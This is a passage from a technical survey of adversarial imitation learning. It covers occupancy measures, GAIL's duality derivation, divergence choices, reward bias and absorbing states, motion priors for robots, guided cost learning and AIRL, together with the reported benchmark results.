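
With γ = 0.9 and a task that never ends, the entries of the occupancy measure add up to 10. The measure is a set of feature expectations with one feature for every state-action pair, and the expected return is the sum of ρ_π(s, a) r(s, a) over all pairs. Policies with equal occupancy measures therefore have the same expected return under every reward, which extends Abbeel and Ng's guarantee beyond rewards linear in the chosen features.

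In a valid occupancy measure, the visits to each state must equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the visits that lead into it. These constraints are linear, so any average of two valid measures is also valid. Each valid measure belongs to exactly one policy, which we can find by dividing ρ(s, a) by the total for that state. We can therefore search over occupancy measures instead of policies, which makes the mathematics much more convenient.

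A learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure exactly has also copied the expert's policy, so cloning and occupancy matching give the same result when done perfectly. They differ when the learner is imperfect. Cloning counts mistakes only in the states the expert recorded. Occupancy matching also penalises a learner for drifting onto the verge, where the expert never drove, because this adds visits to state-action pairs for which the expert's occupancy is zero.

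### The reward as a dual variable

Ho and Ermon's central result concerns the policy that comes out of running IRL and then optimising the reward it found. They work with costs, c(s, a), which are rewards with the sign reversed. They allow any cost function whatsoever and add a regulariser ψ(c), a convex penalty on cost functions that limits overfitting. Maximum causal entropy IRL then chooses the cost c that maximises

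−ψ(c) + min over π of [−H(π) + Σ ρ_π c] − Σ ρ_E c

where H(π) is the policy's causal entropy, ρ_E is the expert's occupancy measure, and the sums run over state-action pairs. The minimum in the middle is a reinforcement learning problem: it is the lowest cost any policy can achieve, with a bonus for randomness. A good c makes the expert cheap compared with the best alternative.

All the terms fit into one expression:

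L(ρ, c) = −H(ρ) − ψ(c) + Σ (ρ − ρ_E) c

IRL looks for the c that makes the minimum of L over ρ as high as possible, and reinforcement learning then finds the ρ that attains the minimum. L is convex in ρ and concave in c, and under these conditions the order of the two steps makes no difference. We can therefore hold the policy fixed and maximise over c first. The entropy does not depend on c, which leaves the maximum of Σ (ρ − ρ_E) c − ψ(c). Mathematicians call this quantity the convex conjugate of ψ and write it ψ*(ρ − ρ_E). The cost has now dropped out of the problem, and the policy that IRL followed by reinforcement learning would produce is the one that minimises

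ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) − H(π)

IRL followed by reinforcement learning indirectly finds a high-entropy policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's, and the regulariser determines how closeness is measured.

The role of the reward is clearest when ψ is constant. If the learner's occupancy differs from the expert's at even one state-action pair, an arbitrarily large cost there makes ψ* infinite, so the learner must match the expert exactly. The problem is then to maximise entropy subject to the constraint ρ(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a) for each pair, and the costs are the multipliers on these constraints. Ziebart and colleagues' reward weights were also multipliers, with one constraint for each feature. Such multipliers are called dual variables, so Ho and Ermon describe IRL as the dual of occupancy matching. The older algorithms adjust the dual variables step by step, which works well when the problem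 inside each step is easy, but here each step involves a full reinforcement learning problem.

On this account, a reward is a set of Lagrange multipliers that constrain the learner to match the expert's behaviour. The argument does not assume that the expert was maximising that reward or any other. It applies to every policy, because every policy has an occupancy measure.

### From regulariser to algorithm

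Exact matching is not useful in practice. A few recorded trajectories cover a tiny part of a large state space, so most entries of the expert's measured occupancy are zero for lack of data. A learner that matched it exactly could never do anything the expert didn't do in the recordings. Ho and Ermon therefore looked for regularisers that tolerate small differences.

Apprenticeship learning is the case where ψ is zero for costs that are weighted sums of chosen features, with a cap on the weights, and infinite for all others. ψ* is then the distance between the learner's and the expert's feature expectations, as in Abbeel and Ng's method. This works with large neural network policies, but the learner may fail to imitate the expert if no cost in the permitted class explains the expert's behaviour. For example, the commuter matched an average journey of 22 minutes with the wrong mixture of routes.

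GAIL's regulariser permits any cost that is negative everywhere. Its penalty is the average of −c − log(1 − eᶜ) over the expert's data, which grows steeply as the cost of an expert action approaches zero. The formula looks arbitrary until we write the cost as c = log(1 − D), with D between 0 and 1. Several terms then cancel, and the conjugate becomes

ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) = max over D of Σ ρ_E log D + Σ ρ_π log(1 − D)

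This is the usual training objective for a classifier that estimates the probability D(s, a) that a pair came from the expert rather than the learner. The best such classifier, or discriminator, outputs

D(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a) / (ρ_E(s, a) + ρ_π(s, a))

At that point the objective equals, up to a constant, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures. This divergence is the sum of the KL divergences from each measure to their average, and is zero only when the measures are identical.

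The same objective underlies generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014 to generate images. In a GAN, one network produces images while another tries to tell them from real ones. GAIL replaces the images with state-action pairs. It starts from a set of expert trajectories and two networks with random weights, one for the policy and one for the discriminator, and repeats these steps:

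1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its trajectories.
2. Adjust the discriminator by one gradient step, so that D rises on the expert's pairs and falls on the learner's.
3. Give each of the learner's pairs the reward −log(1 − D), which is high where the discriminator takes the learner for the expert.
4. Improve the policy on this reward by one step of reinforcement learning, plus an optional bonus of λ times its entropy.

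Step 4 uses trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how much the policy can change in one update. Reinforcement learning is necessary because the environment determines which states follow the policy's actions, and the algorithm has no model of the environment through which to pass the discriminator's gradients. An image generator can learn from those gradients directly because its output goes straight to the discriminator.

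Papers differ on whether D is the probability that a pair came from the expert or from the learner. The formulas here use the expert, a labelling that is now common. In Ho and Ermon's paper, D is the probability that the pair came from the learner, so the two logarithms in the discriminator's objective are swapped and the policy minimises log D.

In the example of the driver with three routes, the expert takes the motorway, the back road and the scenic road with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a new learner takes each with probability one third. The best discriminator outputs 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.333) = 0.68 for the motorway, 0.38 for the back road and 0.23 for the scenic road. The rewards are 1.13, 0.47 and 0.26, so the learner shifts towards the motorway. It should not shift too far at once. If it took the motorway every day, the discriminator's output there would fall to 0.41, while its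 output for the other two routes, which only the expert would then use, would rise to 1 and make their reward infinite.

When the learner's route frequencies match the driver's, the discriminator outputs 0.5 and the reward is 0.69 for every route, so the rewards don't show that the driver prefers the motorway. This follows from the duality result. Without an entropy bonus, which Ho and Ermon left out on eight of their nine tasks, GAIL ends with equal scores for all three routes, the same uninformative answer that the original formulation of IRL gave. GAIL's discriminator is useful during training because its output depends on how the learner currently differs from the expert, but it no longer provides that information once the two match.

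### The control experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. Three were classic problems such as balancing a pole on a cart. The other six used a physics simulator called MuJoCo, with bodies ranging from a two-jointed arm (Reacher) to a humanoid with 376 observed quantities and 17 controls. The experts were policies that TRPO had trained on the true reward, which the imitation methods had no access to. Each expert trajectory supplied only about 50 state-action pairs. They compared GAIL with behavioural cloning and two forms of apprenticeship learning: feature matching in the style of Abbeel and Ng, and a game-theoretic version that minimises the worst shortfall on any single feature.

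| Task (expert trajectories) | Cloning | Feature matching | Game-theoretic | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (1) | 72 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| HalfCheetah (4) | −494 | 734 | 1,008 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| HalfCheetah (25) | 3,719 | 502 | 870 | 4,840 | 4,463 |
| Hopper (4) | 51 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Walker (4) | 32 | 3,648 | 4,946 | 4,878 | 6,717 |
| Ant (4) | 1,612 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
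| Humanoid (80) | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid (240) | 5,661 | 5,192 | 5,146 | 10,362 | 9,575 |

GAIL matched the expert on several tasks with very little data. With more trajectories, behavioural cloning caught up somewhat but apprenticeship learning hardly improved, as we would expect if it was limited by its class of cost functions rather than by the amount of data.

On Reacher, by contrast, cloning did better than GAIL. With four trajectories, cloning scored −11 and GAIL scored −67, worse than the −43 from random actions. A small entropy bonus raised GAIL's score to −32. Cloning may have done so well because reaching for a point takes little time, which leaves little room for errors to compound.

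Some features of the set-up favour GAIL. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, note that Ho and Ermon thinned out the expert trajectories to make imitation harder, and that cloning is competitive with GAIL when given the full trajectories. For the larger simulated robots, the reported averages are also taken over 50 runs of a single policy rather than over several separately trained policies, so they give little idea of how often training fails.

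GAIL also needs a lot of interaction with the environment. On Hopper it learned from about 200 expert state-action pairs but collected 25 million more by running its own policy, roughly as many as TRPO needs when it has the true reward. A simulator can generate these quickly, but a physical robot would take far too long. Ho and Ermon expected that starting from a policy trained by behavioural cloning would make learning much faster.

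### A family of divergences

The Jensen-Shannon divergence used in GAIL is one of many possible choices. For the best discriminator, log D − log(1 − D) equals log(ρ_E / ρ_π), so the ratio of the two occupancies at each state-action pair can be computed from the discriminator's output. Different ways of turning that ratio into a reward correspond to different divergences. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) works this out in detail. It covers AIRL, whose discriminator has a special structure meant to recover a transferable reward, and a new variant, FAIRL. The last column here gives the rewards for the motorway, back road and scenic road when the learner is still choosing uniformly.

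| Method | Reward | Divergence | Rewards for the three routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | −log(1 − D) | Jensen-Shannon | 1.13, 0.47, 0.26 |
| AIRL | h = log D − log(1 − D) | Reverse KL, from learner to expert | 0.74, −0.51, −1.20 |
| FAIRL | −h × eʰ | Forward KL, from expert to learner | −1.56, 0.31, 0.36 |

Reverse KL penalises a learner heavily for doing things the expert never does, but much less for leaving out some of what the expert does. Forward KL does the opposite. The difference matters when the expert has several good ways to do something. If a driver sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, a learner that tries to cover both with one smooth distribution may steer into the middle. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, argue that copying just one of the ways is usually enough, that cloning and GAIL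 often interpolate wrongly between them, and that reverse KL is therefore the better choice. The names can be confusing here too, because *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) calls FAIRL's divergence "reverse KL".

Ghasemipour and colleagues used FAIRL to find out why adversarial methods beat cloning. Both FAIRL and cloning minimise a forward KL divergence, but cloning matches only the expert's actions in the expert's states, while FAIRL also matches the states themselves. If the direction of the divergence explained the gap, FAIRL should have done about as badly as cloning. With four demonstrations on HalfCheetah, however, cloning scored −62, AIRL 8,043 and FAIRL 7,924, and the pattern was similar on three other simulated robots. The gain therefore seems to come from matching the states the expert visits. They call this conclusive, which is a little strong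 for four tasks with three training runs each. The adversarial methods were also trained by interacting with the environment, while cloning was not.

In the route example, however, FAIRL oddly gives the motorway the lowest reward because the expert uses it more than the learner does. Ghasemipour and colleagues describe this effect and suggest that the learner first spreads out into places the expert rarely visits, then gradually moves towards those the expert visits often. In a problem with a single decision, it is hard to see what would bring the learner back to the motorway, since its reward falls further as the learner takes it less often.

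### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

The theory assumes that the task never ends, or at least that all episodes have the same length. Many tasks stop when a robot falls over or reaches a goal, and most implementations give the learner no reward afterwards. The sign of the reward then strongly affects whether the learner prolongs an episode or ends it early. GAIL's −log(1 − D) is always positive, so the learner gains from every additional step, whatever it does in that step. Some papers use log D instead and still call the method GAIL, but this reward is always negative and gives the learner a reason to finish early. AIRL's reward can take either sign, but it tends to be negative at the start of training, when the discriminator can easily distinguish the learner from the expert, so the learner may also end episodes early.

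Kostrikov and colleagues showed this effect by replacing the discriminator's output with a constant 0.5. On Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to keep hopping without falling, the learner received the same positive reward at every step and no information about the expert. It still reached about a third of the expert's score and outperformed cloning. Some of GAIL's success on such tasks may therefore come from a bonus for staying upright.

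The bonus does harm when the expert finishes quickly. Suppose an expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, while a learner goes back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. For this learner, the best discriminator gives rewards of 0.69 for the step from 1 to 2, 1.10 for the step to the goal and zero for the step back. With γ = 0.99, the detour earns 2.44, more than the 1.78 earned by the expert's direct route. In a simulated task where a robot arm had to reach for blocks, a learner trained with this reward failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations.

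Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), an algorithm by Kostrikov and colleagues, fixes this by adding an artificial absorbing state, which the agent enters when the task ends and never leaves. The discriminator trains on steps in this state from both the expert and the learner, so it can learn from the demonstrations whether ending an episode is good or bad. If the expert reaches the goal early, its data contain many steps in the absorbing state, and a slower learner misses the reward for being there.

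DAC also keeps learning from trajectories produced by earlier policies, whereas the original algorithm trains only on those from the current policy. This reduced the amount of interaction with the environment by a factor of about ten on average. Strictly speaking, the old data should be reweighted because earlier policies produced it, but Kostrikov and colleagues found that the algorithm worked well without this correction.

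### Half a million trained agents

By 2021 researchers had proposed so many variants that it was hard to tell which changes helped. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, built one program with more than 50 adjustable choices and used it to train over 500,000 agents. The ten tasks included controlling walking robots and a simulated hand that opens doors and hammers nails. The learner received 11 demonstrations of each task.

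Their results support the diagnosis of reward bias. Without absorbing states, GAIL's positive reward did far better than the other rewards on tasks where good behaviour makes episodes longer, but adding absorbing states removed this advantage. FAIRL's reward did much worse than the others, and Orsini and colleagues suspect that its exponential term produces extreme values. Ho and Ermon had hoped that starting from a cloned policy would speed up learning, but it helped very little because the untrained discriminator quickly made the policy worse.

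Much of the variation came from details that papers seldom discuss. Rescaling the observations often had a larger effect than the choice of reward or reinforcement learning algorithm, and could help or hurt depending on the task. Dropout and weight decay, standard remedies for overfitting, worked nearly as well on the discriminator as techniques designed for adversarial training, and the easier robots needed neither kind of regularisation. Differences between the results of two published algorithms may therefore reflect tuning more than the divergence each minimises.

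Most studies, including Ho and Ermon's, use trained policies as experts. The most worrying finding from Orsini and colleagues is that AIRL's reward did best with such experts, but GAIL's did best with human demonstrations. They suggest that this is due to the divergences the two methods use. The human demonstrators could decide when the task was finished, while the learner's episodes always lasted 200 steps, so an exact match may have been impossible. AIRL's reverse KL puts an infinite penalty on visiting a state the expert never visits, whereas GAIL's Jensen-Shannon penalty stays finite. They had human data for only two tasks, so the ranking could easily change, but the result is a good reason to distrust benchmarks that contain no human data.

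Adversarial training is also difficult because the policy's reward changes whenever the discriminator does. In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) automatically tuned GAIL and a range of related algorithms in a common set-up. Their main advice was to consider non-adversarial methods.

### Motion priors for animated characters and robots

GAIL's most visible successor gives the discriminator a smaller job. An animator who wants a character to cross an obstacle course can easily write a reward for forward progress, but not one for moving naturally. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, add the two parts together:

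r = 0.5 × task reward + 0.5 × style reward

The designer writes the task reward by hand. The style reward comes from a discriminator, called an adversarial motion prior, trained to distinguish the character's movements from those in a collection of motion clips. The clips need no labels, and nobody has to choose which one the character should follow at a given moment.

Motion capture records how a body moved but not the forces at its joints, so the expert's actions are missing. The discriminator therefore takes pairs of successive states as input instead of states and actions. Orsini and colleagues found that leaving out the actions usually reduces performance only slightly. Peng and colleagues also replaced the classifier with a regression trained to output 1 for the motion clips and −1 for the character's motion. They converted its score d into a style reward of 1 − 0.25(d − 1)², with negative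 values set to zero. This reward lies between 0 and 1 and makes training steadier. They trained a humanoid, a dog and a Tyrannosaurus on tasks such as dribbling a ball to a target, using 100 to 300 million steps for each policy.

Here, unlike in GAIL, the character may do things that appear in none of the demonstration clips, provided it does them in the same manner. The designer specifies what it should achieve, so the method does not need to infer anyone's goal.

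Robotics has taken up the idea widely. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Push the Limit*, used it to train a humanoid 1.8 metres tall, which ran 100 metres on an athletics track in about 14 seconds, at an average of 7.14 metres per second. The style reward had a weight of only 0.2. A single discriminator for all movements did not work, because it rewarded any motion that resembled one of the clips, even if the operator had asked for a different motion. The robot stood almost still when it should have turned on the spot. Using separate discriminators for standing, turning, walking and running solved this. The sign of the reward also caused a familiar problem. When the style reward could be negative, the policy learned to end episodes early, so the team shifted the reward to stay above zero.

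Others have changed the discriminator's inputs. *Partial Motion Imitation for Learning Cart Pushing with Legged Manipulators* (2026) restricts them to some of the robot's joints, which separates learning to walk well from learning to push a cart. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ADP*, trained the discriminator on momentum, contact forces and footfalls rather than poses, with reference motions from a trajectory optimiser. Their humanoid withstood pushes 16.7% stronger than with the standard motion prior, at the same 80% success rate, and recovered in about half the time.

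The instability of adversarial training still deters some engineers. *APEX* (2025), a paper on legged robots, calls it a fundamental limitation of methods in this line. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) decided against a discriminator for the Atlas humanoid in *HuMBLE*, a project of the RAI Institute and Boston Dynamics. They object that adversarial training is sensitive to the scale of the reward and the design of the discriminator, and that a learned style reward gives engineers only indirect control over how the robot moves. They first trained a teacher policy to follow recorded human motions, then trained a smaller policy to reproduce the teacher's behaviour from steering commands alone. Further reinforcement learning, with rewards for following both the commands and the recordings, extended the smaller policy to commands that the recordings hardly cover.

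## Recovering a reward that transfers: guided cost learning and AIRL

A policy learned by GAIL or its successors may be useless once a wall moves or a robot loses the use of a leg, but an agent can optimise a reward again in the new conditions. This is the main answer to Ho and Ermon's question of why a learner should bother to find a reward.

In 2016, two problems stood in the way of learning a reward that transfers to a new environment. Maximum entropy IRL could compute Z only with a complete model of the environment, which Google has for its roads but nobody has for a robot arm stacking plates. The learner also had to find the right reward among many that explain the same behaviour in the original environment but can lead to different behaviour in a new one. Guided cost learning removed the need for a complete model, and AIRL, which grew out of it, also tried to resolve the ambiguity between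 rewards.

### Estimating Z by running the policy

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimate Z from sampled trajectories. Write r(τ) for the total reward of a trajectory τ and q(τ) for the probability that the learner's current policy produces it. Then

Z = Σ exp(r(τ)) = E_q[exp(r(τ)) / q(τ)]

The expression on the right is an average over trajectories that the learner produces, so a program can estimate it by running the policy, without knowing the dynamics. Dividing by q(τ) corrects for the learner producing some trajectories more often than others. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

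The accuracy of the estimate depends on the policy used to generate the samples. The driver with three routes had fitted rewards of 0 for the motorway, −1.25 for the back road and −1.95 for the scenic road, so Z is 1 + 0.29 + 0.14 = 1.43. Suppose the learner takes the motorway on one day in a hundred and splits the other days evenly between the other two roads. Each day on the back road then contributes 0.29 / 0.495 = 0.58 to the average, each day on the scenic road contributes 0.29, and each day on the motorway contributes 100. The average is correct in the long run, but after two weeks it will most likely be around 0.43, less than a third of the true value. If the learner instead takes the routes as often as the driver does, every day contributes exactly 1.43, so a single sample gives the correct value.

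The best policy for estimating Z is therefore the one that the current reward predicts for the expert. Earlier sampling methods drew all their trajectories from a fixed distribution, whereas guided cost learning alternates small updates to the reward and the policy. In each round, the robot runs the current policy a few times, and the algorithm adds these trajectories to all the earlier ones and updates the reward. It then improves the policy a little on the new reward, with a bonus for entropy. The reward is thus updated while the policy is still being optimized, whereas the older algorithms solved a complete planning problem for every update of the reward.

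The reward is a neural network that takes the robot's state as input, so nobody has to design features. To constrain this flexible reward, Finn and colleagues penalised rewards that change abruptly over time and, for tasks with a goal, rewards that fail to rise steadily along a demonstration. With small batches, they also had to include the demonstrations in the samples used to estimate Z. Otherwise the network can raise the reward of the demonstrations without raising the estimate, and the apparent likelihood grows without limit.

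The researchers tested guided cost learning on a PR2, a two-armed research robot, after guiding its arm by hand through 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task. One task was to slot a plate into a dish rack. When the researchers wrote their own cost function for this task, the robot moved too aggressively and cracked a plate. With guided cost learning, it succeeded every time after 90 sample runs, while relative entropy IRL, an earlier method that uses fixed samples, never succeeded. The learned reward also transferred to other positions of the rack slot, where a new policy trained on it succeeded every time.

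The other task was to pour almonds into a cup that the robot had to locate by camera. The method succeeded in 84.7% of attempts when it relearned the reward and policy together for each new cup position. When the researchers instead trained a new policy on a finished reward, success fell to 34%. Finn and colleagues conclude that for complex skills the learned rewards explain the demonstrations only locally, and they suggest keeping the policy and discarding the reward. That is sensible for this task, but it gives up the advantage that a reward was supposed to have over a policy.

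### The same algorithm as a GAN

Guided cost learning, like GAIL, alternates between training a policy and training the function that scores its behavior. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) proved that guided cost learning is equivalent to a GAN with a particular kind of discriminator.

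If the expert produces a trajectory with probability p(τ) and the learner with probability q(τ), the best discriminator outputs p(τ) / (p(τ) + q(τ)). An ordinary GAN trains a network to output this whole fraction. But the program already has the learner's policy and can calculate q(τ), so only p(τ) is unknown. Finn and colleagues insert the known q(τ) and model the expert as maximum entropy IRL does, with p(τ) = exp(r(τ)) / Z. If we write f(τ) for r(τ) − log Z, the discriminator becomes

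D(τ) = exp f(τ) / (exp f(τ) + q(τ))

Training this discriminator estimates Z along the way. Since log Z is a constant inside f, the training adjusts it until D averages one half over an equal mixture of expert and learner trajectories. Rearranging that condition gives

Z = E[exp(r(τ)) / (½ exp(r(τ))/Z + ½ q(τ))]

where the average is over the mixture. This is importance sampling again, with the demonstrations among the samples. At this value of Z, the gradient of the discriminator's loss with respect to the reward network is the same as the gradient that guided cost learning follows.

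The learner's side takes one line. If its reward is log D − log(1 − D), the denominators cancel and leave

log D(τ) − log(1 − D(τ)) = f(τ) − log q(τ)

The average of −log q(τ) is the entropy of the learner's trajectories, so the learner maximises reward plus entropy, as maximum entropy IRL requires.

This small change to the discriminator makes the reward recoverable. The best f is log p(τ) whatever the learner is doing, whereas GAIL's discriminator loses its information once the learner matches the expert. For the driver, the best f is −0.36 for the motorway, −1.61 for the back road and −2.30 for the scenic road. The discriminator still outputs 0.5 for every route at the end of training, but f keeps the same gaps of 1.25 and 1.95 as in the maximum entropy fit. Finn and colleagues give this as the reason GAIL has to discard its discriminator.

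### From trajectories to single actions

The equivalence paper contains no experiments. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, implemented the GAN it describes, apparently for the first time, and found that the GAN failed on every task except a simple pendulum. One reason is that a whole trajectory counts as a single example, so fifty demonstrations give the discriminator only fifty examples of expert behaviour, however many steps each contains, and it soon memorises them.

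AIRL therefore judges one state and action at a time:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s))

The policy's probability for a single action takes the place of the probability of the whole trajectory. Training proceeds as in GAIL, but the policy improves on the reward

log D(s, a) − log(1 − D(s, a)) = f(s, a) − log π(a|s)

The background section of the AIRL paper reverses the two terms on the left, which would train the policy to look as little like the expert as possible. The algorithm and the appendix have the right sign, but other papers, including *oIRL* (2020), repeat the reversed version.

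We can work out what f becomes when training succeeds. The learner's policy then equals the expert's, π_E, and the discriminator can do no better than 0.5. That requires exp f(s, a) = π_E(a|s), so f is the logarithm of the expert's policy. In the maximum causal entropy model, π_E(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). Taking logarithms gives

f*(s, a) = log π_E(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s) = A(s, a)

AIRL in this form recovers the expert's advantage. The formula takes the logarithm of the probability that the expert gives each action, which is minus infinity for an action the expert never takes. This is why *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)*, a manual page for the open-source imitation library, requires a stochastic expert.

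The advantage is the potential-shaped reward that only restates the expert's policy, so it does not transfer.

### The blocked room

In a small maze, an agent starts at S and collects a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal, which ends the episode. Going "up" from S leads through one room to the goal, and going "right" leads through two. This example uses ordinary rather than soft values to keep the numbers simple. With γ = 0.9, the upper route has a return of 0.9² = 0.81 and the right-hand route has a return of 0.9³ = 0.729. The expert goes up. The advantage of "up" at S is 0, and the advantage of "right" is 0.729 − 0.81 = −0.081.

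If we now block the upper room, "up" leaves the agent at S. An agent that uses the old advantages as its reward gets 0 each time it pushes against the blocked door and −0.081 if it goes right, with nothing to gain afterwards, so its best plan is to push against the door forever. An agent with the original reward, which depends only on being at the goal, gets nothing by staying and 0.729 by going right, so it goes right.

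Fu and colleagues call a reward disentangled with respect to a set of dynamics if, under every dynamics in the set, it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward. The reward for being at the goal is disentangled, but the advantage is not, because it mixes the expert's goal with facts about the old maze, such as which door led where.

### Separating the goal from the way there

AIRL's remedy is to build the discriminator's f from two networks:

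f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The network g is the reward to keep. It sees only the current state, so it cannot record which action the expert preferred. The network h provides potential shaping and absorbs the information about how to get to the goal. When each action has a single outcome and the true reward depends only on the state, the advantage has the same form:

A(s, a) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

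So f equals the advantage, as it must when training succeeds, if g is the reward and h is the value function. In the maze, g is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, while h is 1 at the goal, 0.9 in the rooms next to it, and 0.81 at S and in the first room on the right. For "right" at S, f is therefore 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.81 = −0.081, as before. After training, the user discards h and gives g to a new agent. In an environment with random outcomes, f is a noisy estimate of the advantage because it uses only the next state that occurred.

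Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant, and h the value function up to a constant, under the following conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the state.
- The dynamics are deterministic.
- The dynamics are "decomposable".
- Training reaches the optimal f.

Decomposability holds if every state is linked to every other. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them.

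The small maze fails this condition. From S the agent can reach the upper room or the first room on the right, so these two are linked, but nothing else is. Adding 1.8 to the true reward at S and subtracting 2 in both of the rooms next to S leaves the value of every route from S unchanged, since 1.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 0. The new reward therefore fits the expert exactly as well as the true one, and it also depends only on the state. But once the door is blocked, an agent can collect 1.8 at every step by staying at S, for a total of 18. If the agent had been able to wait in any room of the original maze, all the states would have been linked, and the expert's failure to wait at S would have ruled this reward out.

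The paper also includes the result that when the true reward depends only on the state, any reward that works under all dynamics must also depend only on the state. This is right for rewards that depend on the state and action. If two actions lead to the same place, the true reward gives no reason to prefer either, so a learned reward that is higher for one of them is wrong in that environment. But the statement also covers rewards that depend on the next state, and it is too strong for those, because potential shaping preserves the optimal policy in every MDP. If an agent in the blocked maze optimised the whole of f instead of just g, it would lose 0.081 every time it pushed against the door, or 0.81 in total if it never stopped, so it would also go right. The advantage fails after the change because it attaches the shaping to the action, regardless of where the action now leads.

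Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that decomposability is too weak a condition when the dynamics are random. They propose requiring that P − I have rank one less than the number of states, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the expert's policy. Their counterexample to decomposability has three states. Two are dead ends, and from the third the agent moves to any of the three with equal probability. The counterexample works if chance determines the next state, but not if the expert determines it by choosing among three actions.

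The new condition does not solve the problem either. In the environment that Snoswell and colleagues used, every action leads to every state with equal probability. All states are therefore linked and the rank is as required, but the expert's behaviour contains no information about the reward. Demonstrations from several environments can help, and Fu and colleagues mention work on this approach.

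econirl's *AIRL*, the documentation of a version for small problems, tells users that the claim of clean reward recovery is "narrow" and validates the method only for rewards that depend on the state alone. That seems a fair reading of the theorems.

### Moved walls and a disabled ant

Fu and colleagues first tried AIRL on random MDPs with 16 states, four actions and a reward of 1 for acting in one state. When g depended only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant. When the learned reward could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered something like the advantage. They then drew new transition probabilities and trained new agents on the learned rewards. Agents trained on the state-only reward behaved optimally, while those trained on the other reward did only slightly better than random.

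The harder tests used simulated physics. In one, a point had to travel round a wall to reach a goal, and the way round moved from the left in the demonstrations to the right in the test. In the other, a four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards before the researchers shrank and disabled its two front legs. The scores are averages over five runs. GAN-GCL is the trajectory-based GAN, and the last row shows an agent trained on the true reward in the new environment.

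| Method | Moved wall | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL, state-action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.8 | 130.3 |
| GAIL, old policy reused | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | −8.5 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only version of AIRL did nearly as well as the true reward, and every other method sent the point towards the old opening. The disabled ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, a gait absent from the demonstrations. This is good evidence that the learned reward captured more than the expert's movements. It was still some way from the true reward, since the ant reached only about 41% of the score possible with the true reward.

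The AIRL agents learned from scratch in the new environment, while the GAIL policy received no further training after the change. The ability to retrain is the claimed advantage of recovering a reward, but it requires more interaction with the environment. Comparing the two versions of AIRL is fairer because both were retrained, and it suggests that restricting the reward to depend only on states accounts for most of AIRL's success at transfer.

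The formula for f also leaves out some choices that helped AIRL. In the physics experiments, g was a linear function of the state, and only h was a neural network. Fu and colleagues also report that rewards from the end of training are often hard to optimise from scratch, because by then the discriminator no longer penalises the mistakes of earlier policies. This resembles the difficulty with the almonds. They reduced the problem by training the discriminator on the learner's behaviour from the previous 20 rounds as well as the current one.

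On ordinary imitation tasks, with 50 demonstrations and no change of environment, AIRL and GAIL were about equally good.

| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1,358.7 | 140.2 | 1,642.8 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −204.7 | 1,238.6 | 139.1 | 1,839.8 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −221.5 | 1,089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
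| Expert | −179.6 | 1,537.9 | 141.1 | 1,811.2 |

Fu and colleagues take this as evidence against the belief that learning a reward makes imitation less efficient. However, the version with an action-dependent reward performed about as well as GAIL but did not transfer. The version that transferred reached only half the expert's score on Half-Cheetah. A user has to choose between them, and the right choice depends on whether the expert's true reward involves actions, which is usually unknown.

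### Later tests

Many later papers used AIRL as a baseline and reported that it imitated badly, transferred badly or both, but not all of them tested Fu and colleagues' claim. *oIRL*, which extends AIRL to policies composed of several sub-policies, tested AIRL on an ant with one shortened leg, where it scored 134, compared with 335 for an agent trained on the true reward. On an ant with legs twice the normal length, AIRL scored −12 and the agent with the true reward 143. AIRL was designed on the assumption that policies don't transfer, so its reward is meant to be optimised again in the new environment. These tests instead moved the trained policy there directly, so they measured how well the policy transfers, not the reward.

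Zhang, Liu and colleagues did test the reward. They suspected that the results depended on the reinforcement learning algorithm inside AIRL, and compared two. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a successor to TRPO that also learns only from recent behaviour. Soft actor-critic (SAC) reuses old data and adds a bonus for keeping the policy random. In four simulated control tasks, AIRL with SAC learned much faster than AIRL with PPO and came close to the expert's performance, provided the policy was updated several times for each discriminator update.

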